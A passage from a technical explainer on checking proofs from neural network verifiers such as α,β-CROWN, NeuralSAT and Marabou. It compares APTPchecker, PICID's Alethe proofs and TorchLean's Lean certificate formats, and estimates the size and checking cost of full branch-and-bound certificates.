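3. For each leaf, it adds the leaf's signs and asks Gurobi whether a solution exists.
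4. It returns "certified" if no leaf has a solution, and "uncertified" otherwise.

The proof file repeats the input box and the output condition, but the published algorithm takes the property as a separate input. Otherwise, a faulty verifier could write a correct proof of an easier property.

The program in step 2 uses the indicators described earlier, where s is 1 if a neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A leaf's signs fix some of the indicators, and Gurobi may have to split on the rest itself.

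In the file above, the leaf z1 ≥ 0 fixes s1 = 1 and leaves s2 unfixed. Even if s2 can take any value between 0 and 1, f is at least 0.1 on this leaf, so Gurobi can rule out f ≤ 0 without splitting further.

Suppose the file splits on z2 instead. Bound propagation with the root's ranges reached only −0.15 on both leaves, so it could not have closed them, but Gurobi can. In the leaf z2 ≥ 0, Gurobi first tries s1 = 0, which requires x ≤ 0 and contradicts x ≥ 0.5. It then tries s1 = 1, where f(x) = x − 0.4 is at least 0.1. The other leaf works the same way, so APTPchecker accepts the proof. APTPchecker would even accept a file whose only leaf has no signs, because Gurobi would then solve the whole verification problem.

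APTPchecker therefore confirms the verifier's answer but not its bounds. If a bug makes α,β-CROWN close a leaf too early, the proof still passes as long as the leaf contains no violation. This is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the property holds. The verifier's cuts and hidden ranges also need no justification, since the checker never uses them. However, the checker has to repeat the hardest part of the verifier's work without the multipliers that the GPU found.

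When Gurobi finds a solution, the solution includes an input that a user can run through the network to check whether it is a real counterexample or only a product of the solver's tolerances.

### Three ways to speed up the checker

**Stabilisation** looks for neurons that are always on or always off within the input box. The checker estimates each neuron's range layer by layer, then uses the solver to tighten the limits on neurons that still look unstable. A neuron found to be stable no longer needs an indicator in any leaf.

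With **pruning**, the checker tries to replace several leaves with one larger case. After confirming a leaf, it tests the leaf's parent. If the parent contains no violation either, the checker skips the leaf's sibling and moves up another level. If the property is true, no node in the tree contains a violation, so a checker with an exact solver and unlimited time could climb to the root. Pruning therefore needs a stopping rule, and it saves time only while the larger problems remain easy to solve.

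**Parallel checking** divides the leaves among processor cores, which is possible because no leaf depends on another.

Compared with the basic checker, pruning raised the number of problems solved by 5% and stabilisation by 36%. Together they raised it by 46%, more than the sum of their separate gains. Duong and colleagues conclude that each creates opportunities for the other. One likely reason is that a parent with fewer undecided neurons is easier for Gurobi to rule out.

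### The evaluation on 400 problems

Duong and colleagues used eight fully connected ReLU networks with 64 to 3,072 neurons and eight convolutional ones with 320 to 3,920. For each network, they sampled 25 robustness properties that hold. A tool counted as solving a problem if it verified the property, wrote the proof and checked it within 1,000 seconds.

| Verifier and checker | Fully connected (of 200) | Convolutional (of 200) | Total |
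|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

This table compares the verifiers as well as the checkers, because a tool that runs out of time during verification never reaches proof checking. The slides for *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* compare the checkers more fairly, on 54 problems that Marabou had verified, with its proofs converted to APTP. The slowest check took 38 seconds with APTPchecker and 785 seconds with Marabou's checker.

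The slides also list a mean time of 4 seconds and a median of 204 seconds for Marabou's checker. These can't both be right, because a median of 204 means at least half the checks took 204 seconds or more, which puts the mean above 100. The mean and median columns are probably swapped. If so, the means are 204 seconds for Marabou's checker and 9 for APTPchecker, which fits the speedup of more than 20 times reported in the slides.

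In a second experiment, the authors ran two configurations each of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The verifiers proved between 337 and 400 of the properties, and APTPchecker confirmed 93.7% to 99.4% of the resulting proofs. The best configuration of each verifier produced quite different trees:

| Verifier | Leaves per proof, mean (median) | Undecided neurons per leaf problem, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
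| α,β-CROWN | 230 (180) | 414 (179) |
| NeuralSAT | 95 (36) | 601 (545) |

NeuralSAT's proofs have fewer leaves, but each leaf is a harder problem for Gurobi. Duong and colleagues suggest that a verifier could deliberately split further, so that the checker has easier leaves to spread over more cores. Engineers could also use the fastest settings during development and switch to settings that produce easily checked proofs once every property holds.

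The proof trees in the APTP experiments are small for a GPU verifier. Without the checker's optimisations, only 17 problems had trees with more than about 2,000 leaves, and the largest had a little over 10,000. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN averaged about 510,000 branches per property. The APTP experiments don't show that solving one mixed-integer problem per leaf is practical at that scale.

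### What an accepted APTP proof depends on

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have around 20,000. But it checks every leaf with Gurobi, a large commercial program that computes in floating point and produces no proof of its answers. If Gurobi wrongly reports that a leaf has no solution, APTPchecker accepts a false proof. α,β-CROWN sometimes uses Gurobi too, so the same error could affect both the verifier and the checker.

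Duong and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the solver is correct, and they suggest running several solvers to guard against mistakes. That would catch many ordinary bugs but might not stop a deliberate attack, since Zombori and colleagues built a network on which Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK all gave the same wrong answer.

In its abstract, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes its checking algorithm as proven correct. It argues that each leaf reduces to a simple linear program that captures the network exactly. This is true only when the leaf's signs and stabilisation together fix every neuron. A typical leaf has hundreds of undecided neurons, so Gurobi usually has to solve a mixed-integer program, which is still exact in theory but requires trust in the solver's own branching and cuts.

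The paper also reports testing the code with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program using symbolic inputs. The test used a version of the checker cut to about 100 lines, with the optimisations removed and Gurobi replaced by a stand-in that accepts a leaf if the numbers describing it add up to at least zero. The main condition was that the program returns "certified" exactly when every leaf passes.

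CrossHair confirmed this on 58 paths before it reached its time limit and ended with the status "unknown". This is some evidence that the loop over the leaves works. The test doesn't cover the code that translates a network into a mixed-integer program. If that code encodes a layer incorrectly, the checker could prove something about a different network.

APTP also can't yet describe many of α,β-CROWN's runs. Each node of an APTP tree splits a neuron, so a run that splits the input has no APTP proof. Duong and colleagues excluded the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks because they have few inputs and needed no neuron splits. The grammar already allows conditions on inputs, such as X_0 ≤ 0.2, so a file could state an input split. To check it, the tree test would have to compare cut points as well as neuron numbers.

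Residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, are also unsupported, but the paper calls this a straightforward engineering limitation. Sigmoid and sine are harder to support because the exact mixed-integer description works only for piecewise linear functions. The checker would need another way to test leaves that contain curved ones.

### Proofs with multipliers

Marabou's proofs include the multipliers that APTP leaves out, stored as a Farkas vector at each leaf, so the checker needs only a matrix-vector product instead of a search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* explains that a proof can also contain lemmas, each of which derives a tighter bound from an earlier one. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation is at most 0, its output is at most 0 too. The checker in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) reads the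 proof from a JSON file and rebuilds the tree in the theorem prover Imandra. It checks the lemmas and the leaves in exact arithmetic, and its developers extract the code to OCaml to make it faster. Desmartin and colleagues later proved such a checker correct in Imandra, so its users have to trust much less than users of APTPchecker do. According to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), however, it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

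PICID is a newer verifier built on Marabou. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that several independent checkers can read. A SAT solver, a program that works only with true-or-false statements, chooses the splits, while Marabou handles the arithmetic. When Marabou closes a case, it gives the SAT solver a clause that excludes that combination of signs. Once the clauses exclude every combination, the SAT solver records the steps that prove this. If a leaf were missing, the solver could not complete the proof, so there is no need for a separate test that the tree covers every case.

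This approach also works when the verifier shortens a clause. PICID analyses the proof of each closed case and drops the signs that the proof doesn't use. The remaining patterns may no longer form a tree, in which case APTPchecker's first step would fail, but a checker can still follow the SAT solver's proof.

Alethe also allows a proof to mark an unproved step as a "hole". Marabou tests each Farkas vector before writing it, and if the test fails, PICID records the step as a hole. The user then knows which steps remain unproved, and another solver can try to prove them.

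Isac and colleagues checked PICID's proofs with Carcara, an independent program that uses exact arithmetic but has not been formally proved correct. More than 99.9% of the proofs passed. PICID gave one unsound answer, and the proof for that answer showed which steps could have caused the error. The networks had at most 1,024 neurons, and the verifier ran on CPUs. PICID writes no proof for problems it solves during preprocessing.

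None of this depends on Marabou's search method. A bound from β-CROWN converts into a Farkas vector, as shown earlier, so α,β-CROWN could in principle write its ReLU proofs in Alethe. To do so, it would have to supply a coefficient for every inequality that a leaf uses, including those that come from hidden ranges and cuts.

*ny*, the verifier by alabsystems, already includes such coefficients in the certificates it writes for plain CROWN bounds. The documented example proves that |x| stays below a limit for every x between −1 and 1. It has no splits because a single bound covers the whole input box. For the SAT ReLU benchmark, *ny*'s developers instead had a Lean checker replay a SAT solver's proofs for all 50 unsatisfiable formulas.

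### TorchLean's leaf file

The closest thing to a direct export from α,β-CROWN is a small JSON file that TorchLean can read. *Verification Certificates*, a chapter of TorchLean's guide, explains how to produce one. The user runs α,β-CROWN through a separate project for training neural controllers, with a modified script that saves each box when the verifier closes it. The format supports only input splits, so it covers the runs that APTP doesn't cover.

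The file contains the root box and a list of leaves. Each leaf has its own box, the lower bounds that α,β-CROWN computed there, and the thresholds those bounds have to exceed. If the verifier cut the worked example at 0 and 0.5, the file could contain these leaves:

| Leaf box | Lower bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 0.6 | 0 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.1 | 0 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.1 | 0 |

Lean tests three things:

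- Every leaf box lies inside the root box.
- Every leaf marked as verified has at least one lower bound above its threshold.
- The dimensions and the lengths of the lists are consistent.

The second test applies the same rule that α,β-CROWN uses to close a case. The file may specify which bound passes, so that Lean doesn't have to search for it. The test is a plain floating-point comparison, so a NaN bound fails it, and Lean would reject a leaf that the verifier had closed because of a NaN.

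A single bound above its threshold is enough to prove a property only if the property's conditions are joined by "or". The file has no field for how the conditions combine, so a property with conditions joined by "and" needs a separate file for each condition.

The Lean checker doesn't verify the lower bounds. Its documentation, TorchLean's *AbCrown Leaf Certificate*, says that the checker runs no bound propagation and recommends it for testing the export and reviewing certificates. The checker couldn't recompute the bounds from the certificate file, because the documented format contains no α or β values and doesn't identify the network. A file with one leaf, a lower bound of 1 and a threshold of 0 would pass the check for any network and any input box.

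### How a missing leaf can pass

The leaves can all lie inside the root box without covering it, so the first test could not detect a gap even with the correct root box. The test is weaker still because the documented exporter computes the root from the leaves, taking the smallest lower end and the largest upper end in each coordinate. Every exported leaf therefore lies inside the root, and the test can fail only if something damages the file after export.

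If the middle leaf is missing from the table above, the smallest and largest ends are still −1 and 1, so the root looks correct and Lean accepts the file. The function g from the section on coverage equals f on the two remaining leaves but drops to −0.65 in the gap, so Lean would also accept a file for the false property that g is always positive.

If the last leaf is missing instead, the root shrinks to [−1, 0.5]. Lean still accepts the file, but a user could notice the problem by comparing the root with the original property.

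TorchLean justifies this design on the grounds that the first case the exporter receives may not be the whole root, so copying its box could give the wrong limits. Reading the root from the property file would avoid that problem and reveal the shrunken root. To detect a gap in the middle, the exporter would also have to record the splits.

The code may no longer match this description. The TorchLean tutorial lists the leaf checker under NN.Verification, but *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the project's overview, puts the certificate checkers under TorchLean/Verify. Anyone relying on the leaf file should check how the current exporter computes the root and whether the checker now tests coverage.

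According to the guide, the leaf file reaches only the first of three levels: a consistent file, a file whose arithmetic Lean can reproduce, and a full proof that the bounds were computed soundly. The developers describe a possible extension in which Lean would recompute each leaf's bound for the network and compare it with the exported one.

### TorchLean's per-node file

TorchLean has a separate format for which Lean already recomputes the bounds. As TorchLean's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta* describes, the file has entries for the nodes of the network's computation graph, where a node is an operation such as a linear layer or a ReLU. An entry can contain:

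- a lower and an upper limit for each value at the node,
- two linear functions of the network's input, one below each value and one above it,
- α values for the lower lines of unstable ReLUs,
- a list called "beta".

Lean goes through the nodes and applies the CROWN rule for each operation, using the network's weights and the file's bounds on the node's inputs. It accepts the file if every linear function in it matches the one Lean computes, up to a small tolerance. This guards against many bugs, but because of the tolerance it is not a proof. Lean also computes each node from the file's values for the previous nodes, not its own, so a small error that passes at one node can grow in later layers.

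Each entry in the "beta" list is 1 if the case requires the neuron to be on, −1 if it requires the neuron to be off, and 0 if it makes no requirement. The name is misleading because the list doesn't contain the multipliers from β-CROWN. Lean uses these values to choose the line for each ReLU, but they don't provide the penalty for inputs outside the leaf.

In the worked example, the leaf z2 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ 0 has the entries 1 and 1. Lean would get a bound of −1.4 from these signs and the original input box alone, whereas the multiplier β = 1 gives 0.1. Of the four leaves, Lean could prove only z2 ≤ 0, z1 ≤ 0, which needs no multiplier. It could prove both leaves of the shorter proof, which splits on z1 alone, because neither needs a multiplier.

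Even then, each file describes one case. A bound that assumes a neuron has a particular sign holds only for inputs where it does, and the format has no tree to show that the case with the other sign is also proved. A complete certificate would need one such file for every leaf, a record of the splits and a field for the real β multipliers.

### From an accepted file to a theorem

Using Lean has the advantage that developers can prove the checker itself sound. TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* contains a theorem that the bounds hold whenever the checker accepts a certificate. The theorem applies to any sound rules for computing a node's bounds from those of its inputs, so plain CROWN, α-CROWN and the version with required signs can share it once someone proves each of their rules sound. TorchLean's *CROWN/LiRPA soundness proofs (overview)* points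 to a separate file with those proofs for the individual operations.

This covers the logical structure of the argument. But the program that a user runs compares floating-point numbers within a tolerance, and a theorem about real numbers doesn't automatically apply to it. TorchLean warns that a successful check shows only that the checker accepted the certificate. Proving that the network has the property also requires the soundness theorem, all its assumptions, and evidence of the acceptance, checked by Lean's kernel (the small program that checks every Lean proof).

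George and colleagues tried out their system on 30 robustness problems for fully connected digit classifiers, in the format that VNN-COMP uses:

| Where the bounds come from | Method | Properties proved (of 30) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with α values | 6 | 14.21 s |
| External program on a CPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
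| External program on a GPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

The external program proved more than twice as many properties, but its results count as checked only after Lean replays the exported bounds. The methods in the table propagate bounds without splitting cases, so the experiment doesn't test a branch-and-bound certificate. In this experiment, Lean also used its fast floating-point numbers, which its kernel can't reason about.

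TorchLean has safer arithmetic available. George and colleagues wrote a bit-level model of 32-bit floating point in Lean, built interval arithmetic on it, and proved that the basic operations enclose the exact results. A checker could use this interval arithmetic to compute its own safe bound for a leaf, without needing a tolerance.

Speed would be the obstacle. One stage of a controller-training task took about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level model, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. Checking a leaf is a different task, but a similar slowdown, of about 80,000 times, would rule out this implementation for trees with many thousands of leaves.

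## What would a full certificate hold, and what would it cost?

No verifier yet writes a certificate for a complete α,β-CROWN run, so the design below is hypothetical. One file would hold the split tree, the multipliers, and the proofs of the cuts and of the hidden neurons' ranges, and a short program could check it. The main obstacle is the file's size. For a network with 1,000 unstable neurons and a tree with a million leaves, it could be 2 GB or 2 TB, depending mostly on how the verifier computes the hidden neurons' ranges.

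### The file and its checker

The certificate would contain:

- a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) of the network file and one of the property file,
- a split tree for each input box and each condition, in which every inner node gives the neuron or input coordinate that the verifier split, and the cut point,
- for each hidden range, the multipliers that prove it, stored at the tree node where the range starts to apply,
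- for each cut, the signs of the closed case that it excludes and the multipliers that closed that case,
- for each leaf, an α for every unstable neuron, a β for every split and a multiplier for every cut that the bound uses.

The checker would work like this:

```
check(network, property, certificate):
  reject unless both hashes match
  for each input box B and each condition f > 0 in the property:
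    visit(root of their tree, B, no facts)
  accept

visit(node, case, facts):
  for each hidden range stored at the node, in order:
    add z >= bound(z) and z <= -bound(-z) to facts
  for each cut stored at the node, in order:
    reject unless bound(f) > 0 on the part of the case it excludes
    add the cut to facts
  if the node is a leaf, reject unless bound(f) > 0
  otherwise, for the value v and cut point s stored at the node:
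    visit(first child, case and v <= s, facts)
    visit(second child, case and v >= s, facts)
```

bound(g) runs one backward pass for g with the stored multipliers and rounds so that the result is never too high. It replaces invalid multipliers with zero and uses plain intervals for any neuron without a stored range. Most of the checker's code would be in this function, because it needs a rule for every operation in the network.

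The checker creates both children from a single cut point, so they can't leave a gap. If the file lacks a child, the checker treats it as a leaf whose multipliers are all zero, which passes only if zero multipliers are enough to prove the property. Each child gets its own copy of the facts, so a range that holds only in one child is never used in the other. If a property joins conditions with "or", each leaf must also record which condition it proves.

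The hashes record which network the certificate belongs to and catch mix-ups early. Soundness doesn't depend on them, because the checker recomputes every bound from its own copy of the network.

For the two-leaf proof of the worked example, the file needs only one split and two α values.

A verifier already holds most of this data in memory. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ version of α-CROWN that stores each α by layer and by the backward pass that created it. The certificate needs almost the same layout. But Luna keeps the tightest range it has found for each hidden neuron, even if later optimiser steps give a wider one, and the α values that produced that range may no longer exist when the run ends. An exporter would have to copy the α values whenever a range tightens, or run one last pass with the final values and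 accept slightly wider ranges.

The checker could also avoid division, as Marabou's does. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* notes that this makes the arithmetic more stable. The backward pass divides only to compute the chord's slope, u/(u − l). If the certificate supplied a line instead, the checker would only have to test it at both ends of the range.

### How large the file would be

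Suppose the verifier splits only neurons, uses no cuts, and stores each multiplier in two bytes. This keeps about three significant decimal digits, so the verifier should round the multipliers before deciding whether a leaf is closed.

If all leaves share the ranges computed at the root, each leaf needs about one multiplier for each neuron that is unstable at the root. The multiplier is an α if the neuron is still unstable at the leaf, or a β if the verifier has split it. These multipliers take 2 kB per leaf and 2 GB in all. The tree adds a few megabytes, and the proofs of the shared ranges add at most another 2 MB.

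If the verifier refreshes the ranges in every leaf, each leaf needs its own proof for both ends of 1,000 ranges. Each of those proofs needs a multiplier for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers. With the unstable neurons spread evenly over L hidden layers, the formula from Wang and colleagues gives

1,000,000 × (L − 1)/L

multipliers per leaf. This approaches a million as L grows, so a leaf takes up to 2 MB and the whole file up to 2 TB.

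There are options in between. If the neurons in a layer share their multipliers, as described earlier, the number falls to 1,000 × (L − 1). The verifier could also refresh the ranges only at some inner nodes, for example once for every 1,000 leaves.

| Hidden ranges | Storage per leaf | Total storage | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed once at the root | 2 kB | 2 GB | 1 million |
| Refreshed once per 1,000 leaves | 4 kB | 4 GB | 3 million |
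| Refreshed in every leaf, multipliers shared within each of five layers | 10 kB | 10 GB | 2 billion |
| Refreshed in every leaf, separate multipliers | up to 2 MB | up to 2 TB | 2 billion |

The second row looks like the best compromise if the verifier needs tighter ranges than the root provides. Sharing multipliers within a layer saves storage but not time, because the checker still needs a separate pass for each end of each range.

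A million leaves is a lot for one property, but not unrealistic. Without cuts, β-CROWN averaged 208,000 branches on a small image classifier. If every branch became a leaf with 1,000 multipliers, the file would take about 0.4 GB.

### How long the check would take

For a fully connected network with a million weights, one backward pass takes about a million multiplications and as many additions. If safe arithmetic makes this equivalent to four million simple operations, and a processor core performs a billion per second, a pass takes 4 milliseconds. A million passes then take a little over an hour on one core.

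Refreshing the ranges in every leaf adds 2,000 passes per leaf to the check. These passes cover only about half the network on average, but would still take about 46 days on one core, or 17 hours on 64 cores.

Larger networks take longer. LeCates and Wu ran Luna on 40 CPU cores with 20 optimiser steps in each direction, and it averaged 45 seconds on image classifiers with millions of weights. That is about one second per step, including the gradient. At this speed, a million leaves with refreshed ranges would take nearly two weeks.

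The verifier does far more work than the checker. It bounds the inner nodes as well as the leaves, so it handles about two million cases. If it takes 20 optimiser steps for each case, and a gradient takes about as much compute as a pass, the total is equivalent to 80 million passes. With shared ranges, the checker needs one million passes.

A formally proved checker could lose this advantage. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, an early checker built with Imandra was about 150 times slower than Marabou's C++ checker on the same proofs. With the same slowdown, the hour of checking would take about a week on one core.

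### Three routes to a trustworthy answer

A checker could solve each leaf again, as APTPchecker does, instead of replaying multipliers. Or the developers could prove the verifier itself correct, so that no run needs a certificate.

| Route | Data for a million leaves | Work for the checker | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve each leaf again | a few MB, as a compact tree | up to a million mixed-integer programs | the solver, and the code that describes the network to it |
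| Replay stored multipliers | 2 GB to 2 TB | 1 million to 2 billion backward passes | the checker |
| Prove the verifier correct | none | none | the GPU and its software |

Re-solving the leaves works best when the tree is small and the network is piecewise linear. It requires little from the verifier, but checking can take much longer than the original verification.

Isac and colleagues compared this route with stored multipliers on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, running everything on CPUs. These are the average times on the problems that every tool solved:

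| Verifier | Verification | Proof checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, leaves solved again | 49 s | 731 s | 780 s |
| PICID, stored multipliers | 226 s | 114 s | 340 s |

NeuralSAT verified 135 properties and PICID verified 95, but only 58 of NeuralSAT's proofs passed the check. Checking ran out of time or memory on another 22, and the remaining 55 answers had no proof to check. For PICID, 94 of the 95 proofs passed and the other had a hole.

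These networks may be an especially bad case for re-solving leaves. They needed no neuron splits in Duong and colleagues' experiments, and if NeuralSAT recorded few splits here too, the solver had to repeat most of the search.

Replaying multipliers works best for large trees with shared ranges. It allows the smallest trusted base, but the verifier has to save much more data and justify every cut and range it uses.

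Proving the verifier correct would cover every future run with no extra work per answer, which would suit someone who checks thousands of properties a day. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, consider this often intractable, because verifiers are complex programs written for speed. They argue that with certificates, only the checker needs such a proof. Even Luna, which only computes bounds and doesn't split cases, has 20,000 lines of code. Isac and colleagues mention a verifier that its developers proved correct, Rocq-NN-Roll, but it handles networks of only a few neurons.

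A correctness proof would also need updating whenever the code changes. A rounding error or a faulty library could still produce a false "verified" unless the proof covered PyTorch, CUDA and the GPU's arithmetic.

Proving individual bound rules is more realistic. Trying to prove the average-pooling rule would have exposed the bug in auto_LiRPA, and the checker needs the same rules anyway. George and colleagues' TorchLean removes another source of error by computing bounds on the same representation of the network that it executes, so there is no translation between representations to trust.

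For α,β-CROWN, the most promising combination is to replay every leaf's multipliers, use an exact solver on the few leaves where this fails, and formally prove the checker's bound rules correct.

### Shorter proofs of the same answer

The tree the verifier builds is rarely the smallest one that proves the property. In the worked example, splitting on z2 and then on z1 gave four leaves. If the verifier uses α = 0 for z2, the bound of 0.6 on the leaf z2 ≤ 0, z1 ≤ 0 holds whatever the sign of z2. That leaf then covers the whole region z1 ≤ 0, so it can replace two leaves once the verifier rebuilds the tree with z1 at the root.

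The other two leaves, under z1 ≥ 0, differ only in the sign of z2. Setting α = 0.5 proves their parent directly, so they merge into one, which gives the two-leaf proof from earlier.

In a large tree, the verifier could work upwards from the leaves and spend more optimiser steps on each parent than it could during the search. It may also have found better cuts since it first tried that parent. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proposes a related technique, which combines the certificates of individual branches into lemmas about their parent that other parts of the proof can reuse.

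The proof stored for each leaf can also be made smaller. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that a contradictory set of linear inequalities in d variables always has a proof of contradiction with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. If a leaf fixes every ReLU as on or off, all its constraints are inequalities on the inputs alone, so a leaf for a controller with five inputs needs at most six nonzero multipliers, even if it has hundreds of splits. The worked example has one input, and the proof of its first leaf combined two inequalities.

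An image with 3,072 inputs already has too many variables for this limit to help, and each neuron that is still unstable adds another. The verifier would also have to search for a proof with few nonzero multipliers, for example with a linear programming solver, because gradient ascent does not specifically search for one.

The certificate could also store less and leave more for the checker to recompute. The checker could even run the optimiser itself without weakening the proof, and the file would then contain little more than the tree. But each leaf would take the equivalent of about 40 passes instead of one, and a leaf with a small margin might fail the check if the optimiser ended at slightly different values.

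### Writing the proof after the answer is known

A verifier that logs every run also logs the runs where the property turns out to be violated. Isac and colleagues found that writing proofs in the Alethe format made Marabou 1.18 to 1.6 times slower on properties that hold and up to twice as slow on violated ones, where the proof serves no purpose.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) suggests verifying with any tool first and producing a proof only if the property holds. The proof-producing run can then be slower. For α,β-CROWN, it could start from the tree that the first run found, merge leaves and search for multipliers that still suffice after rounding to two bytes.

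Elboher and colleagues prove the property for a smaller, abstract network. They remove neurons with similar ranges and add an interval to the next layer to cover everything the removed neurons could have contributed. The certificate contains a proof for the small network and a proof that its possible outputs always include the original network's output.

In the worked example, the second neuron contributes between 0 and 1 to the output. Replacing it with that interval gives 0.6 − ReLU(x) + [0, 1]. For x ≤ 0 this is at least 0.6, so the smaller network is enough to prove the property there. For x ≥ 0 the lower bound can fall to −0.4, so the method has to restore the neuron. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller proofs from this approach, but they present it as work in progress, without an implementation or measurements.

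### Proof minimisation in Marabou

The best measurements of how much a proof can shrink come from Marabou. Its proofs contain a list of multipliers for each leaf and each lemma. Marabou saves lemmas as soon as it finds them, and many turn out to be useless.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes unneeded lemmas in two steps. Whenever the verifier closes a leaf, the first step marks the lemmas that the leaf's multipliers rely on, then the lemmas those rely on, and so on. Once Marabou has finished the part of the tree where a lemma applies, it can delete that lemma if it is still unmarked.

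The second step uses the leaf's slack. Suppose the multipliers show that an expression that should equal 0 is at most −2. If a lemma lowered this limit by 1, the limit without it would be −1, which is still a contradiction, so the proof doesn't need the lemma. The algorithm removes the lemmas with the smallest effects first and stops before the slack runs out. A variant first removes the lemmas that depend on the most others, because removing one may make many others unnecessary.

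Across six sets of benchmarks, the best-performing version reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, while verification took 7% to 20% longer. Most of the reduction came from the first step. On ACAS Xu, the average proof fell from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 59,000 with the first step alone, and to 53,000 with both.

Smaller proofs also helped the verifier finish. The original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems. With the first step alone, it never ran out, and the number of verified properties rose from 82 to 107. The second step saved more storage, but its extra bookkeeping made the verifier run out of memory on some problems again.

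The first step would work for β-CROWN almost unchanged, with hidden ranges and cuts in place of lemmas. It could remove the range of any neuron for which the proof uses only the lower line αz, because that line stays below ReLU for every z. In the two-leaf proof of the worked example, the sign of z1 fixes the first neuron and the second uses only its lower line, so the certificate needs neither range.

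The slack can also make precise ranges unnecessary. In the deeper example, the verifier proved −0.15 ≤ z3 ≤ 1.1, while plain intervals give −0.4 ≤ z3 ≤ 1.6. Using 1.6 as the upper limit lowers the bound on both leaves from 0.04 to about 0.014. That is still positive, so the certificate can leave out the proof of z3 ≤ 1.1. It has to keep the proof of z3 ≥ −0.15, because using −0.4 as the lower limit would make the bound negative.

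Choosing what to remove would be harder than in Marabou, where each lemma has a fixed effect on a given list of multipliers. In a backward pass, a wider range changes the slope of a chord, which changes the coefficients in all earlier layers, so the verifier would have to repeat the pass to test each removal. The algorithm would also no longer be guaranteed to remove as many lemmas as possible from each list.

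The savings would also depend on whether the leaves share the root's ranges. If they all do, leaf multipliers make up nearly all of the 2 GB, and removing unused ranges saves almost nothing. If every leaf has its own ranges, the proofs of those ranges make up nearly all of the 2 TB, and even the smallest reduction seen in Marabou, 37%, would save about 740 GB.
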